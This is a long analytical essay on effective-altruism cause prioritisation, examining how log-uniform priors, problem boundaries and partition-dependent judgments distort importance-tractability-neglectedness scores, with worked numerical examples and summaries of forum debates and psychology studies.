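Some fields may not have logarithmic returns at all. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* sorts opportunities by cost-effectiveness and shows that if the amount of money each level could absorb follows a power law, the marginal return is proportional to one over resources raised to some power, η. Returns are logarithmic only when η is 1, as in Cotton-Barratt's spreadsheet example when people start with the best opportunities. Open Philanthropy modelled GiveWell's returns in 2021 with an η of 0.375, so that doubling the money cuts the marginal return by 23%, compared with 50% under logarithmic returns. Parts that share the same η add up to a whole with that η if their budget shares stay fixed, but parts with different values do not. If one part has an η of 1 and another 0.375, the second comes to dominate as spending grows, and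 the whole's returns become more like that part's.

In the discussion of that post, Cotton-Barratt still leaned towards his own model for important research breakthroughs, but thought a power law might suit opportunities to fund research, because there could be a great many ways to pay for mediocre work. So returns to research funding as a whole might follow a different curve from returns to work on a single question.

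The assumption about heavy tails is also open to doubt. *Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law* fits a power law to the estimated cost-effectiveness of 93 global health interventions and finds a reasonably good match, although simulations suggest that the true tail is thinner than the observed one. The evidence is indirect because the data cover health programmes, while the assumption concerns the benefits of solving one-off problems. If benefits are heavy-tailed, however, only one half of a field contains the outlier, so the two halves will have very different returns.

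New sub-areas may also differ from their parent fields. Cotton-Barratt cites Roland Wagner-Döbler's finding that the number of first-rate contributors grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in new fields. If progress follows a square root, multiplying resources by 10 divides the marginal return by about 3, compared with 10 under the one-over-resources rule. The rule would therefore overstate how quickly a new sub-area loses its advantage as it receives more money. Cotton-Barratt is unsure how well the number of first-rate contributors measures progress.

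### One problem with two routes to a solution

For a single problem, returns are logarithmic only in expectation, because the investigator does not know how much the solution will cost. As a rough test of whether the investigator is uncertain enough, Cotton-Barratt suggests checking that no tenfold range of costs has more than a 30% chance of containing the true cost. A log-uniform prior over four factors of ten passes, because each factor of ten has a 25% chance.

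Suppose a problem has two possible solutions, either of which would be enough. Their costs are independent, and each is log-uniform between $1 million and $10 billion. Funders plan to spend $100 million on each solution. That covers two of the four tenfold ranges, so each solution has a 50% chance of working, and the chance that at least one works is 75%.

Someone who doesn't know about the two routes might treat the whole thing as one problem of unknown difficulty. The same plan spends 200 in total, so suppose this person also doubles the limits of the prior, making it log-uniform from 2 to 20,000. The spending again covers two of the four tenfold ranges, but the chance of success is now 50%.

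Both people have used the recommended prior, with the same width, on the same plan. They can't both be right, because if two routes have independent log-uniform costs, the cost of the cheaper one is not log-uniform. The table shows the chance that the solution arrives within each range of total spending when funders divide money equally between the routes. The last column gives the prior that each of two identical, independent routes would need for the cost of the whole to be log-uniform.

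| Total spending | Whole, if each route is log-uniform | Whole, if the whole is log-uniform | Each route, if the whole is log-uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 20 | 44% | 25% | 13% |
| 20 to 200 | 31% | 25% | 16% |
| 200 to 2,000 | 19% | 25% | 21% |
| 2,000 to 20,000 | 6% | 25% | 50% |

If someone is ignorant about the cost of each route, the whole problem is probably cheap to solve, and if they are ignorant about the cost of the whole, each route is probably expensive. In both cases the other level fails Cotton-Barratt's 30% test, so ignorance about one implies quite definite knowledge about the other. Wider priors reduce the conflict. If each route's cost could span seven or more orders of magnitude, both levels would pass the test, though they still could not both be exactly log-uniform.

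The error is in the opposite direction if the problem needs both solutions. Spending 100 on each then gives a 25% chance of success. Cotton-Barratt notes that breaking a question into sub-questions may not help much in estimating its difficulty, since one sub-question may account for nearly all of the difficulty.

Two of the cases where he expects his approximation to fail involve parts and wholes. In one, a task combines a piece of radically unknown difficulty with a predictable piece that requires 1,000 units of resources. If the difficulty of the unknown piece is log-uniform from 1 to 10,000, the first 1,000 units have no chance of finishing the task, and the next 1,000 have a 75% chance. In the other, a task has a slow but reliable method that requires 100,000 units, alongside a possible shortcut of unknown difficulty. The prior for the difficulty of the whole task then has a spike at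 100,000.

The two people also disagree about the value of extra money. Suppose funders have spent the $200 million and nothing has worked. Cotton-Barratt's formula for a problem that past effort has not solved gives the next million dollars about a 1 in 460 chance of success if it is spent on one of the two routes, and about a 1 in 920 chance if the problem is treated as a single one. So the person who sees two routes thinks the next dollar is twice as likely to solve the problem, and someone who saw ten routes would think it ten times as likely.

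### When the routes share an obstacle

The gap shrinks if the routes' difficulties are correlated. If both routes would cost the same, perhaps because both depend on a single missing idea, then spending 100 on each solves the problem only if that cost is below 100. The chance of this is 50%, the same as for the single problem. If the routes are equally likely to share a difficulty or to be independent, the chance of solving the problem is 62.5%.

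A shared obstacle also becomes more likely when every route fails. Two independent routes both fail 25% of the time, but routes with a shared obstacle both fail 50% of the time, so after two failures the chance of a shared obstacle rises from a half to two thirds. The next pair of millions, one for each route, is then about 1.3 times as likely to succeed as the same money spent on the single problem, down from twice as likely. The effect is far stronger with ten routes. Ten independent routes would all fail less than 0.1% of the time, so if all ten fail, the investigator should be almost certain that they share an obstacle, and the advantage of funding them separately shrinks from tenfold to about 2%.

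Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, builds an economic model of this kind of learning. A solver spends resources to think up new approaches, each of which is independently valid or flawed. The problem is either easy or hard, which determines how quickly work on a valid approach produces a breakthrough. Work on a flawed approach never produces one. After a failure, the solver therefore can't tell whether the approach was flawed or the problem is hard.

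In an invented example, each approach has a 50% chance of being valid, the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and a year's work on a valid approach succeeds 80% of the time if the problem is easy and 10% if it is hard. A year's work on any approach therefore starts with a 22.5% chance of success. If a year's work on the first approach fails, the chance that the problem is easy falls from 50% to 39%, and the second approach's chance of success falls to 18.5%, although nobody has tried it. Wu finds that when the difficulty is uncertain, the best strategy alternates between trying new approaches and returning to abandoned ones. If the solver knew the difficulty, going back would never be worthwhile.

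Doubt about whether a route can work at all also narrows the gap. The log-uniform prior assumes that the problem is soluble, as Cotton-Barratt confirmed in the discussion of *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. For a problem that might be impossible, he would multiply the value of working on it by the chance that it is soluble. Suppose each of the two independent routes has a 50% chance of being workable. With 100 spent on each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 44%. The whole problem has a 75% chance of being soluble, so the chance of success on the single-problem view is 37.5%. If this spending fails, the next dollar looks only 11% better on the two-route view than on the single-problem view.

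### What happens near zero spending

The one-over-resources rule gives an infinite return to the first dollar spent on an untouched problem. Evaluators who could split problems as finely as they liked would always find an untouched part and score it as infinitely good. One commenter on the Pareto post made the same point about power laws, noting that if returns diminish at least as steeply as logarithmic ones, the first work on an untouched problem produces infinite value.

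The lower limit of the log-uniform prior prevents this. If a route must cost at least 1 million, spending less has no chance of success. The return is highest when spending reaches 1 million, and even then the next million has only about a 7.5% chance of solving the problem. Some lower limit is necessary, because giving every tenfold range down to zero the same probability would make the total exceed 100%.

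But investigators have to estimate the lower limit on the cost of success, and that estimate matters most for the smallest parts of a problem. Suppose funders divide a total of 200 equally among independent routes, and the cost of success on each route is log-uniform from 1 to 10,000. With 20 routes, each gets 10 and the chance that at least one works is 99.7%. With 200 routes, each gets 1 and the chance is zero. Between these two cases, the result depends almost entirely on the assumed minimum cost, and investigators rarely know much about that minimum for work nobody has tried.

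### Indifference over rival sets of alternatives

The two-route conflict is an instance of an old difficulty in probability theory. The principle of indifference is to give equal probability to alternatives when there is no reason to favour any of them. A log-uniform prior follows this principle, with tenfold ranges of cost as the alternatives. But there is often more than one way to list the alternatives.

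The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) traces the problem to paradoxes that Joseph Bertrand published in 1889 and illustrates it with an example adapted from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 foot. If every side length is equally likely, the chance that a cube has a side under half a foot is 1/2. Such a cube has a face area under a quarter of a square foot, so the chance is 1/4 if every face area is equally likely, and 1/8 if every volume is equally likely.

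The log-uniform prior gives consistent answers for the cubes. If the sides are log-uniform between 0.1 foot and 1 foot, the chance of a side under half a foot is about 70%. The chance is the same if the investigator works with areas or volumes, because squaring or cubing a log-uniform quantity gives another log-uniform quantity. The physicist E. T. Jaynes defended indifference along these lines, arguing that people should assign the same probabilities to two problems when they have the same knowledge about both. For the same reason, an investigator can measure a problem's difficulty in dollars or in hours at a fixed wage without changing the result.

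Splitting a problem into routes is a different kind of change, because the cheaper of two costs is not a power of either one. Terrence Fine's 1973 objection is more relevant here. He pointed out that someone truly ignorant about a set of alternatives is also ignorant about their combinations and subdivisions. Applying indifference to each of these gives different probabilities. Defenders of indifference reply that unequal probabilities would imply knowledge the person doesn't have. Some critics would rather assign a range of probabilities than a single one, which might be 50% to 75% in the two-route case.

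### Whether any level has a better claim

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had to choose between levels when he tried to derive probabilities from logic. Suppose there are three routes, each of which either works or fails. Giving each of the eight possible patterns of success and failure a probability of 1/8 makes the routes independent, so if the first fails, the third still has a 1/2 chance of working. Carnap would instead give equal probability to each possible number of successes (zero, one, two or three), then divide that probability equally among the patterns with that number. Now if the first route fails, the third's chance falls to 1/3. Spreading probability evenly at this higher level lets people learn about one route from another, which counts in its favour when the routes attack the same problem. It doesn't settle the matter, because infinitely many other weightings also allow learning.

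Michael Huemer's *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* offers a partial solution based on explanatory priority, which favours applying indifference to the facts that explain the others. The whole problem costs as much as its cheapest route, so the routes' costs explain the problem's cost, which favours starting with the routes. But if a missing idea explains why both routes are expensive, the investigator should start with uncertainty about that idea and derive the routes' costs from it. Solvers in Wu's model also invent approaches as they go, so nobody has a complete list of routes when they set the prior.

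An investigator who knows the routes and why they might fail should put priors on the routes and calculate the prior for the whole problem from them. An investigator who can't name the routes has little choice but to put the prior on the whole problem. For an area of many problems, one reason to put the prior on the whole area is that the evidence for logarithmic returns comes mostly from whole fields. Either way, investigators should not put a separate log-uniform prior on every part as well as on the whole.

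The mistake is usually small compared with the other uncertainties in an ITN score. With two independent routes, the value of the next dollar changes by a factor of two, or 0.6 points on 80,000 Hours' scale. With ten routes, it changes by a factor of ten, or two points. 80,000 Hours treats both differences as close calls.

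## Boundary choices that inflate a score

A badly drawn boundary can change a score by a factor of a thousand, whereas wrong assumptions about returns usually change it by a factor of two to ten. The evaluator may not notice the boundary error, because every figure in the calculation can be correct.

### A broad scale over a narrow budget

Suppose a rabies fundraiser says that ending infectious disease in the region would be worth 100,000 years of healthy life, and that funders spend only $2 million a year on rabies. Both figures are true, and dividing the first by the second gives a score of 50 (thousand healthy years per $1 million). But the score is only 10 if both figures are for rabies, and 1 if both are for infectious disease.

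Mismatched boundaries inflate a part's score by a factor of the whole's scale divided by the part's scale, here 100 ÷ 20, or five. The formula's units no longer cancel, because "% of the problem solved" refers to infectious disease in the scale term and to rabies in the tractability term.

The overstatement is largest for the least important parts. Suppose a rare tick-borne fever causes the region to lose another 100 healthy years and receives $100,000 a year. Its score is 1, a tenth of the score for rabies. Using the scale of infectious disease as a whole instead of the fever's own raises its score to about 1,000, which is 20 times the inflated score for rabies. Every part then has the same numerator, so the ranking depends only on which part has the smallest budget. The fever gains six points on 80,000 Hours' scoring scale, far more than enough to change a close comparison.

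Evaluators are more likely to confuse a narrow problem with a broader one when its name is vague than when it is as specific as "rabies". One vague name is "improving institutional decision-making", a cause that some effective altruists work on. An evaluator might estimate its scale by asking how much the world would improve if governments and other powerful institutions made better decisions, then count only the people who say they work on institutional decision-making. But auditors, official statisticians, civil service trainers and investigative journalists also improve those decisions. They have probably made many of the easier improvements already, so the next dollar will achieve less than an evaluator would expect from the small count.

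Suppose, for illustration, that saner institutions would be worth 1,000 units of good, that everyone who contributes to them spends $10 billion a year, and that the people who use the label spend $10 million of that and could deliver at most 1% of the benefit. Dividing the full benefit by the labelled group's spending gives a mismatched score of 100 units per $1 million. Counting all contributors' spending lowers the score to 0.1, while counting only the benefit the labelled group could deliver lowers it to 1. Both corrections match the boundaries, but they give different scores because the first covers everyone's spending and the second covers only the labelled group's. Someone about to join that group should use the score of 1, as long as the 1% estimate allows for what the auditors and journalists have already done.

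An evaluator could also keep the broad scale and the narrow budget but divide tractability by 100, because solving 1% of the labelled group's problem solves only 0.01% of the whole. The answer is again 1. Evaluators seldom cut tractability by that much, and a popular rule of thumb discourages it.

### The "cause-stuffing pump"

According to the rule of thumb, the tractability of most problems lies within a 100-fold range, from ten times less to ten times more than that of a typical problem. The argument assumes logarithmic returns. If a problem is ten times less tractable than a typical one, it takes ten doublings of resources, roughly a thousandfold increase, to make as much progress as one doubling makes on the typical problem. Few soluble problems seem to be that hard, since a thousandfold increase would usually be enough to solve most of a problem. If a problem were ten times more tractable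 than a typical one, a single doubling would solve most of it, and such opportunities are rare.

An evaluator who relies on this rule can raise a problem's score by adding hopeless problems to it, a trick known as the "cause-stuffing pump". For example, a programme to vaccinate 100 people might score about the same as some rival programme. Another 100,000 unvaccinated people live nearby, in a war zone that vaccinators can hardly enter. If the evaluator redefines the problem as vaccinating everybody in the area, its scale rises about 1,000-fold. The denominator barely changes, because almost nobody spends money on the people in the war zone. The evaluator lowers tractability but, following the rule of thumb, does so by a factor of no more than 100. The score is now at least ten times as high, although every extra dollar still goes to vaccinating the same 100 people.

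Tractability should fall by a factor of about 1,000. If 1% more money vaccinated one more person before the problem was enlarged, it still does, but that person is now one of 100,100 instead of one of 100. The larger scale and the smaller tractability then cancel, and the score doesn't change. The rule of thumb fails here because the argument for it assumes that a thousandfold increase in resources would solve most of the problem. That increase would vaccinate only the original 100 people, which would solve 0.1% of the enlarged problem.

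An evaluator can inflate a score this way repeatedly. Once the evaluator has cut tractability by the full factor of 100, making the problem another thousand times larger by adding hopeless cases brings no further cut, so the score rises by the full factor of 1,000. The tenfold gain would be real only if a dollar given to the vaccination programme did nine times as much good in the war zone as among the people it was meant for.

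The same thing can happen by accident when a broad field defines success very ambitiously. "Preparing for the intelligence explosion" is a proposed field concerned with a period in which AI might improve very quickly. Someone estimating its scale may count an ideal allocation of the resources beyond Earth as part of success, which would be enormously valuable but which nobody has a plan for achieving. Even in a well-defined field, an approach may be able to solve only part of the problem. For example, no amount of technical research on aligning AI with human intentions is likely to eliminate the risk from rogue AI.

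The grand version can fairly include the enormous part if current work has some chance of affecting it, but only with an honest estimate of that chance. Suppose the added part is worth 1,000 times the original, and an extra dollar solves a 10,000 times smaller share of it than of the original. Including it then raises the score by 10%. If the evaluator follows the rule of thumb and uses 100 instead of 10,000, the score becomes eleven times as large. When nobody can make such an estimate, it is safer to leave out whatever existing methods cannot reach, which in the vaccination example means going back to the 100 people.

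### "Cause P"

The pump uses a boundary that is too wide. In an online discussion of the framework, one critic showed that a very narrow boundary could produce an even higher score. Suppose helping any poor person is equally cost-effective. Poverty already receives a lot of money, so as a cause it may score badly. The critic picks out one person, P, who receives no aid, and treats helping P as a separate cause. Nobody spends anything on "cause P", so its denominator is zero and its score is infinite, even though helping P is by assumption no better than helping any other poor person.

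Matching the boundaries does not help, because here they already match. The scale covers only P, and so does the budget.

Dividing people into groups does not inflate a score when funding is spread evenly, because each group then has the same score as the whole. In the discussion of *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, Carl Shulman imagined a country of a billion people with a uniform programme of cash transfers. Transfers in one town of 1,000 people have a millionth of the impact of the national programme but are a million times more neglected, so the two differences cancel. The only difference between P and the people in Shulman's towns is that P was left out of the funding.

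Being left out matters only if returns diminish, and the critic assumed that they don't. If they don't, dividing by the existing budget is a mistake for poverty as a whole as well as for P.

With diminishing returns, P is a better recipient than someone who has already had help, but not infinitely better. Suppose P lives on $700 a year, a neighbour lives on $700 plus $300 of aid, and the benefit of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to a person's income. A dollar then does about 1.4 times as much good for P as for the neighbour. The ratio is no longer infinite because its denominator now counts all of P's income, from any source, instead of only aid.

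A defender of the framework replied that the infinite score is an edge case and does not make the framework useless. Economists use price elasticities, which compare the percentage change in sales with the percentage change in price, although these also break down when the price is zero. The defender accepted that comparisons need restrictions, but thought that comparing malaria with diabetes by scale and neglectedness was clearly meaningful. For hard, high-stakes decisions, he preferred to argue directly about the value of extra money.

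The reply deals with infinite scores better than with the choice of boundary. A cause with a budget of $1,000 isn't a mathematical edge case, but its score can be nearly as absurd. Malaria is easy to accept as a natural unit because funders, doctors and researchers already treat it as one, but many of the causes that effective altruists argue about have no such established boundaries.

*Against neglectedness* describes a related fault in the tractability term, which it treats as fatal. 80,000 Hours measures progress against a percentage increase in resources, so a problem that nobody has worked on appears unsolvable, because any progress requires an infinite increase. At the least, an untouched problem has no score, since one factor is infinite while another is zero or undefined. The good done by the first dollar, which the factors are supposed to produce, is still well defined, but the evaluator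 has to estimate it without dividing by the budget.

### Counting by label, or only the familiar sources

Evaluators often estimate the spending on a problem by looking for organisations that describe their work as addressing it. This misses anyone who does the same work for a different reason. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* gave rainforest protection as a neglected answer to climate change, and named Cool Earth and the Carbon Fund as two of the few organisations working on it. A commenter, jackva, replied that this was "very wrong empirically". He wrote that hardly anything in climate philanthropy is as well funded as natural solutions and that, as he remembered it, philanthropists spend more on conservation than on climate change altogether. A group that protects a forest for its wildlife also keeps the carbon in the trees, but would not appear in a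 list of climate charities.

The people who make such lists tend to know some funders much better than others. They are most likely to go wrong where many kinds of work contribute to the same result, or where their own network supplies only a small part of the money. Someone with a new method can also go wrong. A biotech worker in the same discussion described a company that built sensors from aptamers, molecules that bind to a chosen target. The company had almost no competitors in aptamer biosensors but a great many in laboratory tests, because customers who want to measure a substance don't much care which molecule does the binding.

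The denominator should include all work that has used up opportunities of the kind the next dollar would fund. The conservation group's money has already protected some of the cheapest forest, so it belongs in the budget for protecting rainforests. Competing tests belong in the aptamer company's denominator for the same reason. Past work can belong there too, even if it failed, because someone may have tried the promising method years ago and abandoned it.

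By the same test, an evaluator can also count too much. In the rainforest discussion, a commenter named Arepo observed that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had operating expenses of $203 billion in 2022 and was fairly keen not to end the world, so all of that could be viewed as spending on AI safety. He added that programmers spend their careers trying to make code do what they want, even if nobody calls it safety. Shulman replied that total spending on AI safety was a few hundred million dollars and that the teams working on it at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were small. The two counts differ by a factor of several hundred, or more than five points on 80,000 Hours' scale.

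Shulman had the stronger argument. Most of what Alphabet pays for, such as advertising software and data centres, barely uses up the opportunities for preventing an AI catastrophe. But some commercial work does use them up. Shulman's own list of relevant fields included training models on human feedback and attacking models to find their weaknesses, which companies also do for commercial reasons. So Arepo fairly objected that there is no reason to assume in advance that a whole group is unconcerned with safety. An evaluator who counts only people with "safety" in their job title will miss some work that belongs in the denominator.

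### Unrepresentative slices

Nobody can add up everything the world has ever spent on a problem, so evaluators compare samples, such as American spending on farmed animal welfare and on wildlife conservation in 2023. This is reasonable if the sample covers about the same fraction of total spending on both problems, because the fraction cancels. Otherwise, the comparison is wrong by the ratio of the two fractions.

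Suppose Americans spend $50 million a year on one problem and $100 million on another. Judged by American spending alone, the first looks twice as neglected. But if Americans provide 10% of the world's spending on the first and 50% on the second, the world spends $500 million on the first and $200 million on the second, so the first receives two and a half times as much money. The comparison based on American spending is off by a factor of five, which is 50% divided by 10%.

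Counting only one year's spending can mislead in the same way. Suppose two research fields each receive $16 million this year. One has doubled its budget every year since it began, for a total of about $32 million. The other has received $16 million a year for 20 years, for a total of $320 million. If research findings stay useful, total spending is the better measure, and the older field has received ten times as much. A comparison of this year's budgets would score the two the same. Annual figures are right for a service such as nursing, where last year's hours don't help this year's patients. Future spending can matter too, since a problem about to attract many funders is less neglected than its present budget suggests, unless useful work has to happen before they arrive.

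Counting only money distorts a comparison when volunteers do much of the work on one problem and paid staff do most of it on the other. Errors from counting only part of the resources tend to be smaller when the two problems are similar, because their resources are then more likely to have a similar mix of countries, years and volunteer work. For example, a partial count is safer for comparing two diseases than for comparing a disease with a political cause.

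The fix is to estimate, even roughly, what fraction of the total each slice covers. In the American example, guessing 10% to 20% for one problem and 40% to 60% for the other would be enough to show that the ranking was probably backwards.

### Narrowing the boundary after the fact

People can also change a problem's boundary after someone has acted on its score, to explain why a project in a crowded field did well. In March 2025 tlevin (2023), in *tlevin's Quick takes*, a thread of short posts on the EA Forum, argued with deliberate exaggeration that the concept of neglectedness had been "a disaster for EA". In tlevin's experience, people often reject an idea because the field is "not neglected" when a closer look would show good opportunities in it. The post gave two examples of crowded fields where effective altruists had done well. The world spends more than $2 trillion a year on scientific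 research, yet Open Philanthropy's science programme had supported Nobel Prize-winning work on designing proteins by computer. In US politics, effective altruists had started or funded polling and message-testing that outcompeted the established organisations.

Michael Dickens disagreed and could not think of any good intervention that wasn't neglected. He replied that "scientific research" is too broad a category, and that calling it crowded is like saying shrimp welfare isn't neglected because people give a lot of money to animal shelters. He added that if the polling was about AI safety, then as far as he remembered nobody else had been doing it. tlevin said the polling was not about AI safety. tlevin accepted the point about science but thought it applied equally to other fields that people call "not neglected", including US politics. tlevin thought political campaigns were bad at strategy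 and had left many easy improvements unmade.

Karthik Tadepalli then defended the heuristic, writing that "Every neglected field is a subset of a non-neglected field." He argued that great grants inside a crowded field are therefore no evidence against the heuristic, which is meant to find the neglected part. But any successful project also belongs to some category small enough to be neglected, even if that category contains only projects exactly like it, so finding such a category afterwards is no evidence for the heuristic either.

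Dickens's claim that good interventions are always neglected can be tested only if a good intervention could turn out not to be neglected. Suppose a funder lists 100 lines of work within US politics, records how much money each already receives, and spreads its grants evenly over the list. Some years later, ten of the grants have done very well. If eight of the ten were in the half of the list with less money, neglectedness was probably a useful guide. If five were, it was no guide. But if the funder names the lines of work only after seeing the results, it can describe each of the ten as the only project of its kind, and therefore neglected, whichever ten succeeded.

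The description also has to leave out how good the work was. "Nobody was polling the public about AI safety" is informative because anyone can look for earlier polls. The claim that few laboratories were designing proteins by computer when Open Philanthropy made its grant is also informative, because counting the laboratories and their funding at the time could show it to be false. "Nobody was doing good political polling" is uninformative because any project that beats its competitors was the only one doing the work that well. A boundary drawn around good work therefore makes every success neglected by definition.

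If tlevin's account is right, this makes the politics example stronger evidence against the heuristic than the science one. Established organisations were already polling and testing messages, and newcomers still did better, so earlier funders had apparently not taken the best opportunities. Even then, the example would not prove much, because it is one success that tlevin chose, with no count of similar attempts that failed. In *kuhanj's quick takes*, kuhanj later called US politics a central example of impact lost by using neglectedness as a shortcut, but did not feel able to give details in public. One reply said it was hard to give much weight to evidence that nobody could see.

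"Neglected" can also mean that no one else will solve a problem if the funder doesn't, which the funder can check in advance. Benjamin Tereick suggested that counting the other people working on a problem helps to predict this, and tlevin conceded that the count was relevant. Tadepalli gave the example of a world in which many think tanks and funders already planned to poll the public on AI safety. Paying for such a poll there would change little, however important the subject. The boundary here includes whoever would otherwise pay for the same project. It can be much narrower than the boundary for diminishing returns, which includes everyone who has already used up similar opportunities. A donor might find that no one else would fund a particular poll, but that a hundred earlier polls had left little to learn from it.

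Another commenter, calebp, thought the neglectedness measure was sound and the problem was how people scope the area. For example, he considered information security in the US government not very neglected, but considered security standards for the data centres that train the most advanced language models neglected. This narrow boundary is legitimate because he named the narrower area as something to work on and did not need to know how the work would turn out.

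#### Neglected compared with what?

A claim of neglect can also be untestable because it doesn't specify a comparison. *everything is neglected* distinguishes two common meanings, receiving less funding than would be ideal and receiving less than other causes, and argues that both are usually uninformative for a donor. Almost any worthwhile cause has less funding than would be ideal. The essay recommends comparing a cause with the other places where the donor might realistically give.

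Arepo and Shulman ran into this difficulty when discussing aid to poor countries. Rich countries give nearly $200 billion a year in official aid, and Arepo thought that if this counted as neglect, the word needed serious refinement. Shulman answered that much of the money serves political goals, that most of a billion people live on less than $700 a year, and that the world economy is worth over $100 trillion. Arepo pointed out that almost any cause receives a small share of the world economy. Shulman then made a better case by including scale. Aid is small compared with the number of people in extreme poverty and how much a dollar would help them, and that comparison could have shown that the cause was not neglected.

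### A broad label that hides a neglected part

The opposite mistake is to reject everything in a broad category because the category as a whole is well funded, without checking the causes within it. *Against neglectedness* counted 4 charities that appeared to focus on factory farming among the 76 on Wikipedia's list of animal charities based in the United Kingdom. According to the essay, most effective altruists would probably regard factory farming as by far the most important near-term cause in the area. If factory farming accounted for half of the scale of animal welfare and received the same share of money as of charities, about 5%, it would score roughly ten times as high as animal welfare as a whole. The share of charities is only a crude guide to the share of money, since some animal charities are far larger than others.

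The same essay complains that people dismiss climate change in this way. Its author had repeatedly heard that the problem was "not very neglected". The essay also notes that 80,000 Hours' profile of climate change had listed the roughly $8 billion a year that the US government spent on direct climate efforts as an argument against working on the problem. That spending lowers the average score of climate work but is weak evidence of how neglected any one kind of climate work is. However, the mistaken claim about rainforests was also about a supposedly neglected part of climate change, so an evaluator who assesses part of a crowded field has to count the money there as carefully as anywhere else.

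A small budget is stronger evidence that an approach is difficult when the field is crowded, because thousands of specialists may have looked at the approach and moved on. The biotech worker made this point about neglected solutions in general, though he called it only a heuristic. A small budget is weaker evidence when something else could explain it. For example, donors to animal charities may give less to help chickens because they care more about dogs and donkeys, which is no evidence that chickens are hard to help.

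New methods also raise the question of which past spending to count. Fracking made it possible to extract oil and gas from rock that earlier drilling could not exploit. An evaluator who counted all past spending on oil would have concluded that few good opportunities remained, while one who ignored that spending would have treated the easy deposits as if they were still in the ground. The sensible boundary covers the newly accessible deposits, their scale, and the money already spent on reaching them.

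An evaluator can score preparation for nuclear winter, the collapse in harvests that could follow a nuclear war, as a separate problem without inflating its score, provided they narrow the scale along with the budget. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* reports that funders spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on preventing nuclear war. They spend only a small fraction of that on limiting the harm afterwards. ALLFED, for example, researches foods that people could produce without sunlight. The scale of this narrower problem must be the harm that better preparation could prevent, multiplied by the chance that a nuclear winter happens. If the chance is 1%, using the full harm of a nuclear winter would overstate the score a hundredfold. As one commenter pointed out, the chance also depends on the larger field. If spending on prevention halves the risk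 of war, it also halves the value of preparing to feed people afterwards.

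## Measured effects of regrouping on judgments and rankings

An evaluator who uses the same boundaries for a problem's scale and its budget still has to estimate the scale, often with little to go on except judgment. Psychologists have found that such judgments change with how people divide up the possibilities, an effect they call *partition dependence*. Their participants estimated probabilities or divided money among students, charities and investment funds. They did not judge how neglected a problem was, but evaluators do similar things when they guess how much harm each cause does and then divide a budget between causes.

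### Probabilities that follow the categories

Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, described the same event to people in two ways. For example, they might ask for the probability that Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week, which brings two possibilities to mind, that Sunday is the hottest day or that it isn't. Or they might ask for the probability that the hottest day of the week will be Sunday, which brings seven days to mind. The answers should be the same, but in four studies they leaned towards 1/2 with the first kind of wording and towards 1/7 with the second.

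The effect seems to be real but smaller than it first looked. In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) set their criteria for success before repeating the work. They called the replication mostly successful, but found weaker effects that depended more on context than they had expected.

Decision analysts, who help organisations make choices under uncertainty, often ask clients to assign probabilities to a list of events that covers every possibility. The analysts choose the list, and their choice can affect the answers. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found in five studies that people's answers shift towards an even spread over the listed events, whether these are separate events or ranges of a continuous quantity. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start by giving every category the same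 probability and then adjust too little for what they know.

Suppose a client's knowledge supports a 10% chance that a project will cost more than $100 million, but the client starts from an even spread across the listed cost ranges and adjusts only three quarters of the way toward 10%. If the list has one range below $100 million and one above, the client starts at 50% and ends at 20%. If the analyst splits the upper range into three, the client starts at 75% and ends at about 26%. The principle of indifference recommends the same even spread to people with no relevant knowledge, so people who start from it share the principle's problem that different lists give conflicting probabilities.

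Earlier researchers found a similar effect with fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways a system can fail. People who saw a tree with some branches missing gave too little probability to the missing causes. People may think of a cause more easily when a diagram names it, interpret the categories differently, or guess what the experimenter wants, but Fox and Clemen found that these explanations could not fully account for their own results.

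The bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but top experts in decision analysis still showed it. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which untrained people gave a lower and an upper probability instead of a single one, and these also depended on the categories.

If estimates of scale move towards equal shares in the same way, the smallest items on a list gain the most. In the invented region with malaria, measles, rabies and the rare tick-borne fever, the fever causes 0.1% of the harm and receives 0.1% of the money. Suppose an evaluator looks up the budgets but guesses each disease's share of the harm, and the guesses move a tenth of the way towards an equal 25% each. The estimate for rabies rises only from 20% to 20.5%, while the estimate for the fever rises from 0.1% to 2.6%. The fever's score therefore rises from 1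 to about 26, overtaking rabies, which scores about 10.

The scores change a lot if the evaluator also guesses the budgets, with the same drift. The fever's estimated budget also becomes 26 times too large, so its score returns to 1. The estimated budget for rabies more than doubles, which cuts its score to about 5. Drift in both guesses makes neglected problems look less neglected than they are, while drift in the scale alone makes problems look neglected when they aren't. For diseases, an evaluator can avoid both errors by using records of deaths and spending. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the evaluator has to guess the scale, and only the budget can come from records.

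### Money that follows the categories

In one of the six studies in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* (Fox, Ratner and Lieb, 2005), students at Duke University decided how to distribute financial aid among families in different income brackets. The choice of brackets could affect such decisions. Suppose a form has five brackets below $75,000 a year and one above. Someone who divides the aid equally among the brackets would give five sixths of it to families below $75,000. If the form had one bracket below that figure and five above, the same person would give those families one sixth.

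People do not follow the brackets that mechanically, but Williams et al. (2020) report that even those who rely on need when dividing the aid are heavily influenced by them. In *Partition Dependence in Financial Aid Distribution to Income Categories*, Xing, Williams and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with a procedure that stressed how arbitrary the brackets were. Strong effects remained even when participants saw both sets of brackets. An evaluator who sees that a field could be divided in two ways may therefore still lean towards the division they are working with.

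In another of the studies, participants divided a donation between international and local charity funds, then divided the local share among the local funds. With one international fund and four local ones, an even split at each step would give the international fund half the money, whereas an even split over a single list of five would give it a fifth. Donors who choose between broad causes before choosing projects within them use a similar procedure, so how they group the causes can shift a lot of money before they compare any projects.

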